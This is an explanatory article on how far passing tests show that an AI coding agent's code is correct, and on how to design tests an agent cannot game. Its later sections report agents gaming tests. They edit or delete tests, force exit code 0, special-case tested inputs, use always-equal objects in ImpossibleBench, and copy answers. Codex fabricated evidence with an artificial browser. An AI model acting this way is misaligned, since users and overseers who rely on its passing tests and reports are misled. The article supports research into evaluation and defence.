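# Passing tests as evidence that an AI coding agent's code is correct, and how to build tests the agent cannot game

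## What a passing test result shows

An AI coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands without a person directing each step. It usually stops when the code passes the project's tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. The people who asked for the work often take a pass as proof that the code is correct. Many of the benchmarks that rank agents and the training systems that reward them also use passing tests as the measure of correctness. Agents now write more code than developers can read, and *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes how this leaves developers relying on the test suite for oversight.

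### Tests, oracles and exit codes

Suppose a developer asks for a function, `merge_intervals`, that takes a list of half-open intervals such as [1,3), which contains the numbers from 1 up to but not including 3. The function must return sorted, non-overlapping intervals that cover exactly the same points as the input. That requirement is its specification, the statement of what the program should do. A specification can be written as a sentence, as here, or as a formula in logic, or it can be an existing program whose behaviour the new one must match.

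The following version contains a fault:

```python
def merge_intervals(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], end)
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

When two intervals overlap, this code keeps the end of the interval that starts later, but it should keep the larger of the two ends. It correctly merges [1,3) and [2,6) into [1,6) because the later interval also has the larger end. However, it merges [1,10) and [2,3) into [1,3), which loses everything from 3 to 10.

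Here is a test for the function:

```python
def test_overlap():
    assert merge_intervals([(1, 3), (2, 6)]) == [(1, 6)]
```

The line that starts with `assert` is an assertion, a condition that has to be true when the program reaches it. If it is false, Python raises an error and the test fails. A test suite is a collection of tests, and a test runner, often pytest in Python projects, finds them, runs them and reports the result. Like any other program, the runner returns a number called the exit code to the operating system when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other value means a problem. Developers call a test run that returns 0 "green". If `test_overlap` is the only test in the suite, the run is green even though the function is faulty.

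Somebody had to know that [1,6) was the right answer. An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. It can be an expected value that a person worked out by hand, a rule, or another program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of about 700 publications, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden.

### How an agent's work ends at 0

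Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, advises users to give the agent a check it can run, such as a test suite or a build that returns an exit code. The agent then does the work, runs the check, reads the result and revises until the check passes. Without a check, it stops when the work looks done, and the user has to find the mistakes. Users can also enforce the check with a "Stop hook", a script that keeps the agent from ending its turn while the check fails. Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row, so a run can still end without a pass. The Japanese software company Classmethod gives a similar example of a goal, which tells the agent to keep working until `./test.sh` exits with 0, for at most five turns.

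Agent developers have also trained models to run tests repeatedly until they pass. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, on real coding tasks, partly for this purpose. The same announcement says it is essential that users review all of the agent's code by hand before using it.

An agent's message that "tests pass" is less direct evidence about the code than the test runner's exit code. In *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, the developer Holloran (2026) describes two agents that made the same change on the same day and both reported passing tests. Both changes failed within minutes on the project's continuous integration (CI) server, which reruns the checks on every proposed change. When he asked, one agent said it had read only the end of the test output. Holloran now requires agents to paste the runner's summary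 line, for instance that 3,933 of 3,933 tests passed, because he can compare it with the server's log in seconds. He concedes that an agent could still make the line up, but the failures he saw were careless summaries, for which the rule is enough.

### From exit code 0 to "the code is correct"

Even a real 0 from a real run supports the conclusion that the code is correct only through a chain of assumptions:

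1. The test process ended normally and the 0 came from the runner.
2. The runner executed the tests that the developer intended.
3. The assertions in those tests held.
4. The assertions express the specification.
5. The specification expresses what the person wanted.
6. On inputs that no test tried, the code behaves as it does on the tested ones.

An exit code can bear only on the run itself, and even there it leaves a good deal open. pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven values:

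| Exit code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | pytest collected the tests and all of them passed |
| 1 | The tests ran and some failed |
| 2 | The user interrupted the run |
| 3 | An internal error occurred |
| 4 | The command line contained a usage error |
| 5 | pytest collected no tests |
| 6 | The run exceeded the maximum number of warnings |

The operating system records the exit code but not how it was produced. An agent can therefore tamper with a result by writing code that runs inside the test process and ends it with exit code 0, even if tests failed. A misleading 0 also happens by accident. People and agents often shorten long output with a command such as `pytest | tail -5`, which prints only the last five lines. In Bash, a common command shell, the exit code of the whole line is by default that of `tail`, which returns 0 whether or not a test failed.

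A passing result does not by itself show that the intended tests ran, because a run without tests has no failures either. Python's built-in runner, unittest, used to return exit code 0, which signals success, when it found no tests. In *Unittest*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a contributor to the Linux distribution Debian explained that Debian runs a package's tests whenever it builds the package. If a new version moved its tests to another folder, the build could go from running the whole suite to running nothing and still succeed. pytest already returned 5 in this situation, and unittest followed in Python 3.12. The new rule at first also applied to files in which every test was marked to be skipped, which surprised users. A later change to the *unittest runner* in CPython, the standard implementation of Python, exempted these files because the runner had at least found the tests,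 so a unittest run can still pass without executing any.

A filter can also let a test run pass without running every test. In an example from Code Maven's *No test selected*, pytest collects five tests, a filter on their names deselects all five, and pytest exits with code 5. If the filter had selected just one test and it had passed, pytest would have exited with code 0 without running the other four.

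pytest also offers markers that change how a test counts. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests* explains that they keep the suite green while some tests cannot succeed. A "skip" leaves a test out, for example a Windows-only test on a Linux machine or a test that needs a database which is not available. An "xfail" declares that the developer expects the test to fail, perhaps because of a known bug. By default neither an expected failure nor an unexpected pass makes the run fail, and the summary hides the details unless the user asks for them. The documentation's own demonstration contains seven tests, several of which assert something plainly false, and pytest reports "7 xfailed" and no failures. These are reasonable tools. But a developer who knows that `merge_intervals` loses points, writes a test for [1,10) and [2,3) and marks it xfail until someone has time for a repair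 will get a 0 from a suite that documents the fault.

Holloran's agents mostly made a simpler mistake, which was running the wrong checks. Some ran the project's ordinary style check while the CI server ran a stricter one. Others ran the tests but no type checker, even though the test runner discards type annotations without checking them. In one case, the whole suite passed locally on version 24 of the JavaScript runtime Node, but one test failed on the server under version 26, which was fast enough to expose a timing problem.

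A test run is best at showing that the assertions held, if the test has any. pytest counts a test as passed when it finishes without raising an error. A test that calls `merge_intervals([(1, 10), (2, 3)])` and never checks the result therefore passes, even though the function returns the wrong answer for that input.

### The oracle problem

Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a program's output for a given input is correct. In their survey, Barr and colleagues point out that researchers have worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but that none of those advances supplies the expected outputs. A program can generate a million lists of intervals in seconds, but without a way to judge the answers it can detect only crashes, and the faulty `merge_intervals` does not crash. Barr and colleagues also note that most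 industrial software has no formal specification, and that people have to check the outputs.

The survey gives the matter a precise form. A test oracle *D* is a function that takes a record of a test (what the tester did to the program, and what the tester then observed) and returns true or false. It may be partial, that is, it may give no verdict on some records. Barr and colleagues compare it with an imaginary oracle *G*, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. Then:

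- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)* for every record *a*: it accepts only right behaviour.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*: it accepts all right behaviour.

An unsound oracle accepts some wrong code (a false pass), and an incomplete one rejects some correct code (a false failure). Oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and nobody has access to *G* except in trivial cases. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore treats oracles as heuristics, which help people make decisions but are sometimes wrong.

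`test_overlap` has an incomplete oracle because it accepts only [1,6). The pair [1,3) and [3,6) also meets the specification as worded, since it is sorted, does not overlap and covers the same points. Perhaps the developer wanted the fewest possible intervals and forgot to say so. In that case, the assertion matches the developer's intention and the specification needs fixing. The test result can't show whether the assertion or the specification is wrong.

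In a larger case, an agent's code passed every correctness test but failed to meet an unstated requirement. The agent's task was to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version was about six times faster, but as Lorica (2026) retells it in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, the agent had stopped storing data. The values in the benchmark followed a pattern, so the program calculated each one when the benchmark requested it.

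Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use this case to separate two ways in which a pass can mislead. They describe an agent's work as a loop that revises a program *P* until an evaluator *E* accepts it:

*E(P, R, M)* = pass

*R* stands for the written requirements and *M* for the conditions that the evaluation assumes, such as inputs, workloads and hardware. The "requirement gap" lies between *R* and what people want. In this case, nobody had written down that a store must keep the values its users supply, and the researchers admit that they would not have thought of it either. The "model gap" lies between *M* and the world where the program will run, in which real users store values that no formula can reproduce. The two gaps needed separate fixes, a better requirement for the first and less predictable test values for the second.

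The fault in `merge_intervals` is more ordinary. Its output of [1,3) for the input [1,10) and [2,3) violates the specification, and this input is well within the conditions anyone would assume. The function passes only because the suite never tests that input. Krentsel and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap" and argue that it can in principle be closed for fixed requirements and conditions. They do not think anyone can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed, because people discover what they want partly by using the program, and the world keeps changing after the tests have run.

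### Inputs that no test tried

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the classic argument about untested inputs. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The circuit accepts 2^54 different pairs of numbers, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users need every one to be right because they do not know in advance which ones they will ask for. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

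The saying has exceptions. Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them. For `merge_intervals`, this is feasible only if the inputs are tightly restricted. If the endpoints are whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are 4,950 possible intervals and about 24.5 million lists of two, which a computer can test quickly. There are about 600 trillion lists of four, which would take 19 years to test at a million calls per second. Each answer would still need an oracle to determine whether it was correct.

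So testers sample, and they assume that an untested input will behave like some tested one. How well this assumption holds depends on the code. Two intervals with four different endpoints can be disjoint, partly overlapping, or nested. The faulty function treats every partial overlap the way it treats [1,3) and [2,6), so one test is enough for all such pairs. That test provides no evidence about nested pairs, which the function always gets wrong. Dijkstra likewise concluded that testers cannot convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, and that their only hope is to take its internal structure into account. He also warned that larger programs are less likely to be correct, because if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of about *p^N*. With 100 components at 99 percent each, that is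 37 percent.

### Why the shortcut usually works

Software developers have relied on passing tests for decades, mostly with good reason. Tests take little effort to run and can be run after every change, so they catch a fix in one place that breaks something in another. Many were written because somebody had encountered or foreseen a specific failure, such as losing data to a nested interval, though the exit code does not show this. When a programmer tries to write a correct function and does not shape it around the tests, passing them is a by-product, so the tests sample behaviour that nobody has tailored to them.

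Test quality matters more when an agent keeps trying until the tests pass. Suppose each version it writes is correct with probability *p*, and is wrong but passes the tests with probability *q*. If correct versions always pass, attempts are independent, and the agent stops at the first version that passes, that version is correct with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). For an easy task with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.03, this is 95 percent. For a hard task with *p* = 0.03 and the same *q*, it is 50 percent. The hard task takes more attempts on average, but the person who receives the result sees a passing run in both cases.

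Real attempts are not independent, because the agent reads the failure messages and revises its code. This raises *p* when a message helps the agent find a real fault, but raises *q* when the easiest fix works only for the tested case.

### What a non-gameable test definition requires

Gaming a test means obtaining a pass by some route other than meeting the specification. A test definition is non-gameable when meeting the specification is the only practical way for the agent to pass. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on what the agent can do: a test file that one agent cannot edit may be open to another that has administrator rights. The requirements are these:

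- The agent cannot change the tests, the runner, the environment or the reported result. If it can edit `test_overlap`, it can make any function green.
- The agent cannot read the tests. With this one test in view, a function that returns [1,6) for every input is enough.
- The agent cannot predict the inputs. The shortcut in the key-value store needed only the pattern in the benchmark's values, and an agent that has seen many interval exercises could guess [1,3) and [2,6) without opening the file.
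- The tests do not share the mistakes of the code's author. Someone who forgets nested intervals while writing the function will probably forget them again while writing its tests.
- The tests are strong enough to detect faults, which developers can measure by planting small deliberate ones, called mutants. Adding a nested interval to the input does not guarantee detection. Given [1,10), [2,3) and [3,12), the faulty function first shrinks its result to [1,3), then extends it to [1,12), and returns the right answer.
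- The tests accept every correct solution. A false failure does particular harm in an agent's loop, because the agent will discard correct code and go on revising until the output suits the test. For `merge_intervals`, an assertion that checks order, overlap and coverage would accept both [1,6) and the pair [1,3) and [3,6), and it would still reject [1,3) as the answer for [1,10) and [2,3).

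## When the same agent writes the code and the tests

An agent that writes a function such as `merge_intervals` will often write its tests too, basing both on the same interpretation of the request. If the tests pass, that shows the function and the tests agree with each other, but it is much weaker evidence that either matches the request.

### One misreading in two places

Suppose the agent overlooks the word "half-open" and takes (1, 3) to mean the whole numbers 1, 2 and 3. On that reading (1, 3) and (4, 6) leave no gap, so the function should join them. The agent writes a function that does so, along with a test:

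```python
def test_adjacent():
    assert merge_intervals([(1, 3), (4, 6)]) == [(1, 6)]
```

The test passes, although [1,6) includes the points from 3 up to 4, which neither input covers. A correct function would fail this test. The agent could add fifty more tests without finding the mistake, because it would work out every expected value from the same misreading. A different model might share that misreading.

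*Coding Triangle* (2025) gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect by running each language model's solutions to programming problems on test cases from the same model. When the model supplied only the inputs, and a correct solution supplied the expected outputs, the pass rate was up to 5 percent higher than on the real tests. When the model supplied the outputs too, the difference reached 40 percent. On some problems that a model could not solve at all, its program still passed all of the model's tests.

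### Expected values copied from the code

An agent can also skip the reasoning and record what the program does. An agent that runs the faulty `merge_intervals` on a nested pair and finds the output plausible may write:

```python
def test_nested():
    assert merge_intervals([(1, 10), (2, 3)]) == [(1, 3)]
```

This test protects the fault. When somebody repairs the function, the test will fail and make the repair look like the mistake.

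EvoSuite and Randoop, two test generators for Java that long predate language models, assume that the current program is right and write assertions to match it. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) examined whether language models do better. One experiment gave four models a correct assertion with either the correct code or a slightly altered, faulty version, and asked whether the assertion was right. When given the most context, GPT-4o-mini accepted the correct assertion 60 percent of the time with correct code and 47 percent with faulty code. The paper concluded that the models mainly captured the code's actual behaviour, though descriptive test and variable names helped them guess what the programmer had intended.

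Later models have the same weakness. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used 318 Java methods with real, documented bugs and ran every generated test on both the faulty and the repaired version. Each model wrote about 3,500 tests. When the prompt contained the faulty code, an average of 138 of these tests asserted the buggy behavior and 104 exposed it. With the repaired code in the prompt, 16 asserted the buggy behavior and 304 exposed it. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from repaired code also tended to write the most bug-asserting tests from faulty code.

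The same study tested a remedy in which the model first described what the method was meant to do, then wrote tests from that description without seeing the code. The number of tests that exposed the bug rose from 104 to 187, and the number that asserted the buggy behavior fell from 138 to 113. Most of the benefit disappeared when the code stayed in the prompt beside the description. The remedy is only partial because the model bases the description on the faulty code.

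Many test-writing tools make matters worse by keeping only tests that pass. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then wrote tests for the changed code and revised each one for up to six turns to try to make it pass. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code, and a tool that keeps only passing tests would have discarded all of these. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) also warns about this kind of filtering.

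Tests that treat faulty behavior as correct also tend to keep doing so. Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests through up to 49 later changes, and 83 to 91 percent still accepted the fault at the end. In Qiskit and pandas, the developers' own tests caught fewer than 8 percent of these faults during those changes.

The assertions are a bigger problem than the inputs. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had five models write programs for tasks from four benchmarks, and tested the programs with model-written suites that ran as much of the code as possible. At least one test input produced a wrong output on about a third of the faulty programs, but the assertions flagged only 1 to 2 percent of the faulty programs. The cases were deliberately hard, because the researchers had removed the faults that almost any test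 reveals and had generated half of the original programs from flawed task descriptions. When they hid the code and asked for new assertions based on the task description, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

### Easy inputs and stand-in components

Programmers tend to test a function on the case they had in mind while writing it. For `merge_intervals`, that is likely to be a partial overlap such as [1,3) and [2,6), which even a version that doesn't sort the intervals would merge correctly.

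Agents also make tests easier to pass by replacing parts of the program with mocks. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database or a payment service, that returns whatever the test's author specifies. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that uses one is evidence that the program works only if the mock behaves like the real component. For example, a calendar might use `merge_intervals` to show when a room is busy. A test of the calendar could replace that function with a mock that always returns [1,10). The test would pass even though the real calendar would show the room as free from 3 onwards.

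*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million changes that developers and agents made to 2,168 software projects in 2025. Among the changes that touched tests, 36 percent of the agents' changes added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the others. The difference may partly reflect which projects use agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that combining data across projects, as this comparison does, can hide or even reverse the differences within individual projects.

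An agent can build a stand-in for an entire environment. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the software engineer Dan Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex which change had introduced a user interface bug. Codex named a plausible change and, when Luu asked for proof, produced a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu then tried both versions by hand and found that the change had nothing to do with the bug. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the expected result. Evidence that an agent constructs for its own theory may not support that theory, whether or not the agent means to deceive.

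### How much a pass is worth

A short calculation shows what this does to the value of a green run. Let *p* again be the probability that the code is right before anyone runs the tests, and let *d* be the share of wrong programs that the suite catches. The probability *q* of wrong code that passes is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If correct code always passes, the earlier formula *p*/(*p* + *q*) becomes

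P(correct | pass) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

If the code has a *p* = 0.70 chance of being correct before testing, and the suite catches 80 percent of wrong programs, the chance that the code is wrong but still passes is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. A pass then raises confidence to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.06), or about 92 percent. If the suite catches only 20 percent, that chance is 0.24, and a pass raises confidence only to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.24), or about 74 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but a pass from a weak suite adds little confidence.

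A test suite that catches more of the other faults can still be worse overall if it repeats the misreading behind the code. Suppose three quarters of the wrong programs result from misreadings that the tests repeat, and the tests catch 80 percent of the rest. They then catch 20 percent of all wrong programs. Even if the agent improved its tests until they caught every fault except the misreadings, they would catch only 25 percent, and a pass would raise confidence in the code to only 76 percent.

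The assumption that correct code always passes is also optimistic, as `test_adjacent` shows. If the weak suite rejected half of all correct programs, a pass would lower confidence that the code is correct from 70 percent to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.24), or about 59 percent.

### Luu's experiment with 30 testing instructions

If agents write poor tests by default, telling them to use a better technique might help. Luu tried this in September 2026 by asking agents to implement Zstd, a widely used data compression format, in Rust. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at medium and very high effort. Luu used 26 prompt conditions, most of which named a testing technique or tool and one of which gave no testing instruction. Four further conditions supplied a "skill", a file of instructions that the agent can open when it seems relevant. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each effort level, for about 4,800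 runs. He counted a run as a success only if the finished program passed all of his hidden tests, which gave the agents no feedback while they worked.

No technique clearly beat giving no instruction, which scored well above average. Luu read through what the agents had done and found that they rarely used the techniques in a way that could have helped:

| Instruction | What the technique involves | What the agents mostly did |
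|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | Checking a general condition on many generated inputs | Checked a few simple conditions; with the library QuickCheck, 63 of 160 runs checked only one |
| Fuzzing | Feeding the program randomized inputs | Sent random bytes that the program rejected at once |
| Mutation testing | Planting small faults to see whether the tests notice | Wrote ordinary tests and made a few loose edits to the code |
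| Differential testing | Comparing the outputs of separate implementations | Wrote the same thing twice |
| Verus, Lean 4 | Proving statements about programs | Proved simple facts about parts that seldom had bugs |
| Alloy, Spin, TLA+ | Checking a simplified model of the design | Modelled aspects that had little to do with the actual bugs |

In nearly every condition, agents relied on ordinary hand-picked tests and added the requested technique to them. The exceptions included 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, in which agents generated random inputs with a valid structure. Half of those 10 runs found real bugs. The two conditions in which agents used Proptest, a property-based testing library for Rust, scored well above average. Proptest reduces a failing input to a simpler one, which sometimes helped agents find the cause of the failure. Kani, a tool that checks Rust code directly, caught one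 significant bug in 160 runs.

In the most instructive failure, agents often forgot to reverse some streams of bits between writing and reading, as Zstd requires. Many had written a test for this, but with a palindromic input such as 0110, so the test passed whether or not the program reversed the bits. An input such as 0010 would have exposed the mistake. Similarly, when agents tested a feature that handles four streams of data, they made all four identical, so the test could not detect a program that mixed them up.

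In another common bug, many agents replaced the last plus sign in the correct formula, `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`, with `|`, which combines bits without carrying. The two versions give the same result whenever `byte2` is 0, but when `byte1` is 0 and `byte2` is 1, the correct result is 32,768 and the faulty one is 32,512. Some agents used automated solvers to prove properties related to this calculation and then wrote the wrong version anyway.

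Some proofs were vacuous, meaning they would hold for any program. One Verus proof assumed that three numbers were greater than zero and no larger than a certain limit, then concluded exactly that. Verus correctly accepted the proof, but the result provided no information about the Zstd code.

In the differential tests, agents struggled to check their own work independently. None of the 160 runs produced two complete implementations. When agents did write two versions of some part, and comparing them might have revealed a bug, they put the same bug in both. Luu also told agents to audit their code after writing it. Of the 160 agents, 151 reported a problem and changed something, but they often repeated their original mistake in the audit.

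Luu's own skill, which he wrote in about two minutes, got the highest score. It told agents to list likely mistakes and alternative interpretations before writing code, then find a check that would distinguish between them, preferably with asymmetric or boundary inputs. It also told them to derive risky results again in a fresh context, without looking at the code, and to generate random inputs that reach interesting parts of the program. With this skill, a larger share of the randomized tests were meaningful. However, agents almost never used a fresh context, and they did no better on the reversed bits. In one run, the agent identified the bit order as a risk, derived the answer separately, audited the code, and still missed the bug because its test input was a palindrome.

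Luu warns against reading much into the ranking. The instruction "Make no mistakes", which he included as a joke, scored slightly higher than no instruction, although the agents behaved no differently. A popular testing skill scored almost as well as no instruction, partly because the 16 agents that ignored it or opened it late all succeeded. Some striking early results disappeared when he corrected errors in his setup. Chance alone can also produce sizeable gaps. If all 30 conditions had a true success rate of 50 percent and were run 160 times each, the best would still score about 58 percent on average. The experiment also covers only one main task and one model. Luu's observations of what the agents did are therefore stronger evidence than the scores.

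### What agents' tests add when they fix real issues

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a more common kind of work, repairing existing software, in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Models that wrote more tests did not solve more issues. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4 percent of the issues and solved 71.8 percent of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking created test files for 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent.

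Models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for the same model. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so for nearly all the issues and solved 359, as many as before. Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 fewer when given a similar request. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write new test files, the two models solved 13 and 9 fewer issues, respectively, and Kimi processed about half as much input text. None of the differences in solved issues was statistically significant. The tests may still have helped, because the results for Kimi are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. Agents could also still run the projects' existing tests.

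The contents of the test files help explain the small effect. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare wrote more print statements than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per solved issue. Agents were largely using the files to see what the program did. This is a sensible way to investigate a bug, but it leaves the agent to judge whether the printed value is right.

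### Whether writing the tests first helps

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test, watches it fail, and then writes just enough code to make it pass. An agent that works in this order cannot copy expected values from code that does not exist yet, and the initial failure shows that the test can fail. One set of instructions in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) requires assertions "derived from the issue, never from what the code currently returns". It also requires the agent to confirm that the test fails for the right reason, because a misspelled import would make it fail too.

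*On the risk of coding before testing* (Charoosaei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first advantage. It found that tests written after faulty code caught 14 percent of faults, while tests written independently caught 25 percent. In the earlier calculation, that improvement would raise confidence after a pass from 73 to 76 percent. Writing `test_adjacent` first would not have helped, because the agent would have misread "half-open" before writing anything.

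Telling an agent to work this way has had mixed results. In Luu's experiment, the instruction doubled the number of tests but led to below-average scores. Agents given the instruction had failing tests before doing substantial work on the code in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none without it, but they often left out the hard cases. The programmer Yossi Kreinin suggested to Luu that someone who has not yet written the code knows less about where it will be difficult. *TDAD* (2026) measured regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. Telling agents to write tests first, without saying which existing tests to check, produced a regression rate of 9.94 percent, higher than with no such instruction. The researchers concluded that agents need a procedure less than they need to know which tests their change might affect.

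More structured systems have done better. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), a test-driven process for building web applications raised accuracy in one configuration by about 16 percentage points, from 67.8 percent. The gains were inconsistent when the model Qwen3.5 both wrote the application and interpreted the test failures. It misjudged some results, tried to fix code that already worked, and ran out of attempts before reaching the real defects. *TDD-Agent* (2026), which revises tests and code together, also outperformed the methods its developers compared it with, but many of its remaining failures occurred because its own tests missed a defect. Writing tests first can improve an agent's work, but the developer still needs other evidence that the result is correct.

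### What an agent's own tests are good for

Some tests do not depend on how the agent interprets the task. A crash is nearly always wrong, so calling `merge_intervals` with an empty list can expose a version that reads the first interval without checking that there is one. Self-written tests also catch slips, where the agent understood the task but wrote something else. In *Coding Triangle*, models' solutions failed some of the models' own tests, partly because of such slips, so the tests were still worth running.

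Tests that record current behaviour are useful for detecting regressions. If an agent later rewrites `merge_intervals` to make it faster, its old tests will show whether the answers have changed. Konstantinou and colleagues recommended model-written assertions for this purpose, and found that these assertions usually detected slightly more planted faults than EvoSuite's did. A failure means only that the behaviour has changed, so somebody still has to decide whether the old answer was right.

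An agent's tests are most useful when the expected result comes from a source other than the agent. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared model-written and human-written tests on real Python bugs, and concluded that generating tests is most valuable when someone is fixing a known bug and can describe it to the model. Suppose a user reports that a room booked from 1 to 10 appears free from 3 onwards. The agent can turn the report into a test that expects the booked interval [1,10), check that the old function fails it, and keep the test to catch the bug if it returns.

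## How agents get a pass without correct code

The agents in Luu's experiment often wrote weak tests, but they were mostly trying to produce a working program. An agent can also game the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking when passing the tests counts as a training reward or a benchmark score.

### Four routes

Suppose a developer adds a test that expects `merge_intervals` to return [1,10) for the intervals [1,10) and [2,3). The faulty function returns [1,3), so the test fails. An agent that does not repair the function can still turn the run green in several ways:

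| Route | What the agent might do | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the tests | Alter the expected value to [1,3), delete the test or mark it xfail | An edited test file |
| Interfering with the runner | Change the settings so that the runner leaves the test out, or make the process return 0 | Altered settings, or code that has nothing to do with intervals |
| Fitting the visible cases | Return [1,10) for exactly this input | Code that treats the tested inputs separately |
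| Fetching the answer | Copy a finished version from the project's history or the web | Commands that open or download it |

Changing the tests or interfering with the runner leaves the function as faulty as before. Fitting the code to the visible tests changes the function's behaviour only on the inputs in those tests. Fetching the answer often produces correct code, because the agent copies a solution that has already been checked. A developer who only wants a working function may not mind, but the pass no longer shows that the agent can solve the problem itself, which is what a benchmark is supposed to measure. In a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) similarly record tampering with the evaluation and access to held-out data as separate offences.

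### Gaming and unfinished work

An agent can get a false pass by mistake or by gaming the test. The faulty `merge_intervals` passes `test_overlap` because its author forgot nested intervals, but an agent that read the test and decided to handle nothing else might submit exactly the same code. A reviewer can tell the two cases apart only from the record of the run, which includes the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and any reasoning it wrote down.

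*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into a rule. It calls a pass "unearned" if the work does not show the ability the task was meant to test. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the record also shows a concrete way around the evaluation, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. In one violation, the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer and invented a constant that made its calculation produce a matching result. In another unearned pass, an agent wrote all seven tests the task asked for but put them in a new file instead of the existing one. The grader should have rejected this, but nothing suggests that the agent was exploiting the grader.

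Applying the rule takes judgment. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, violations and other unearned passes. They agreed on 31, and the same researcher was harsher on each of the other eight.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, or gaming the tests, includes a category for "heuristic solutions", which work on many inputs without solving the problem. In one, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a program that tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, with a comment that most large test cases probably had that answer. The researchers considered this undesirable but did not count it as reward hacking, because it could have been the agent's best effort at a problem it could not solve. Either kind of false pass gives users wrong answers and calls for better tests, but after gaming, the developer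 may also need to restrict what the agent can access.

### Tests that contradict the specification

On most tasks, a researcher has to inspect the code to tell whether an agent passed by cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by using tests that correct code would fail. They took competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench and real software issues from SWE-bench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value was wrong, as if `test_overlap` expected [1,7) for the inputs [1,3) and [2,6). In the "conflicting" version, the tests required two different results for the same input.

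The researchers instructed agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A pass therefore meant the agent had violated the specification or changed the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that the known correct solution and the unrepaired code both failed the altered tests.

GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 49 percent. Pass rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where each problem involves a single file, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of its one-off tasks. More capable models generally had higher pass rates, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

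The models also used different methods. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their gamed passes. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for the tested inputs, made a function count its calls so that it could return a different result for the same input the second time, and replaced values with objects that compare as equal to anything. In one task, the tests required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that was equal to every string, so both assertions passed without a change to the test file.

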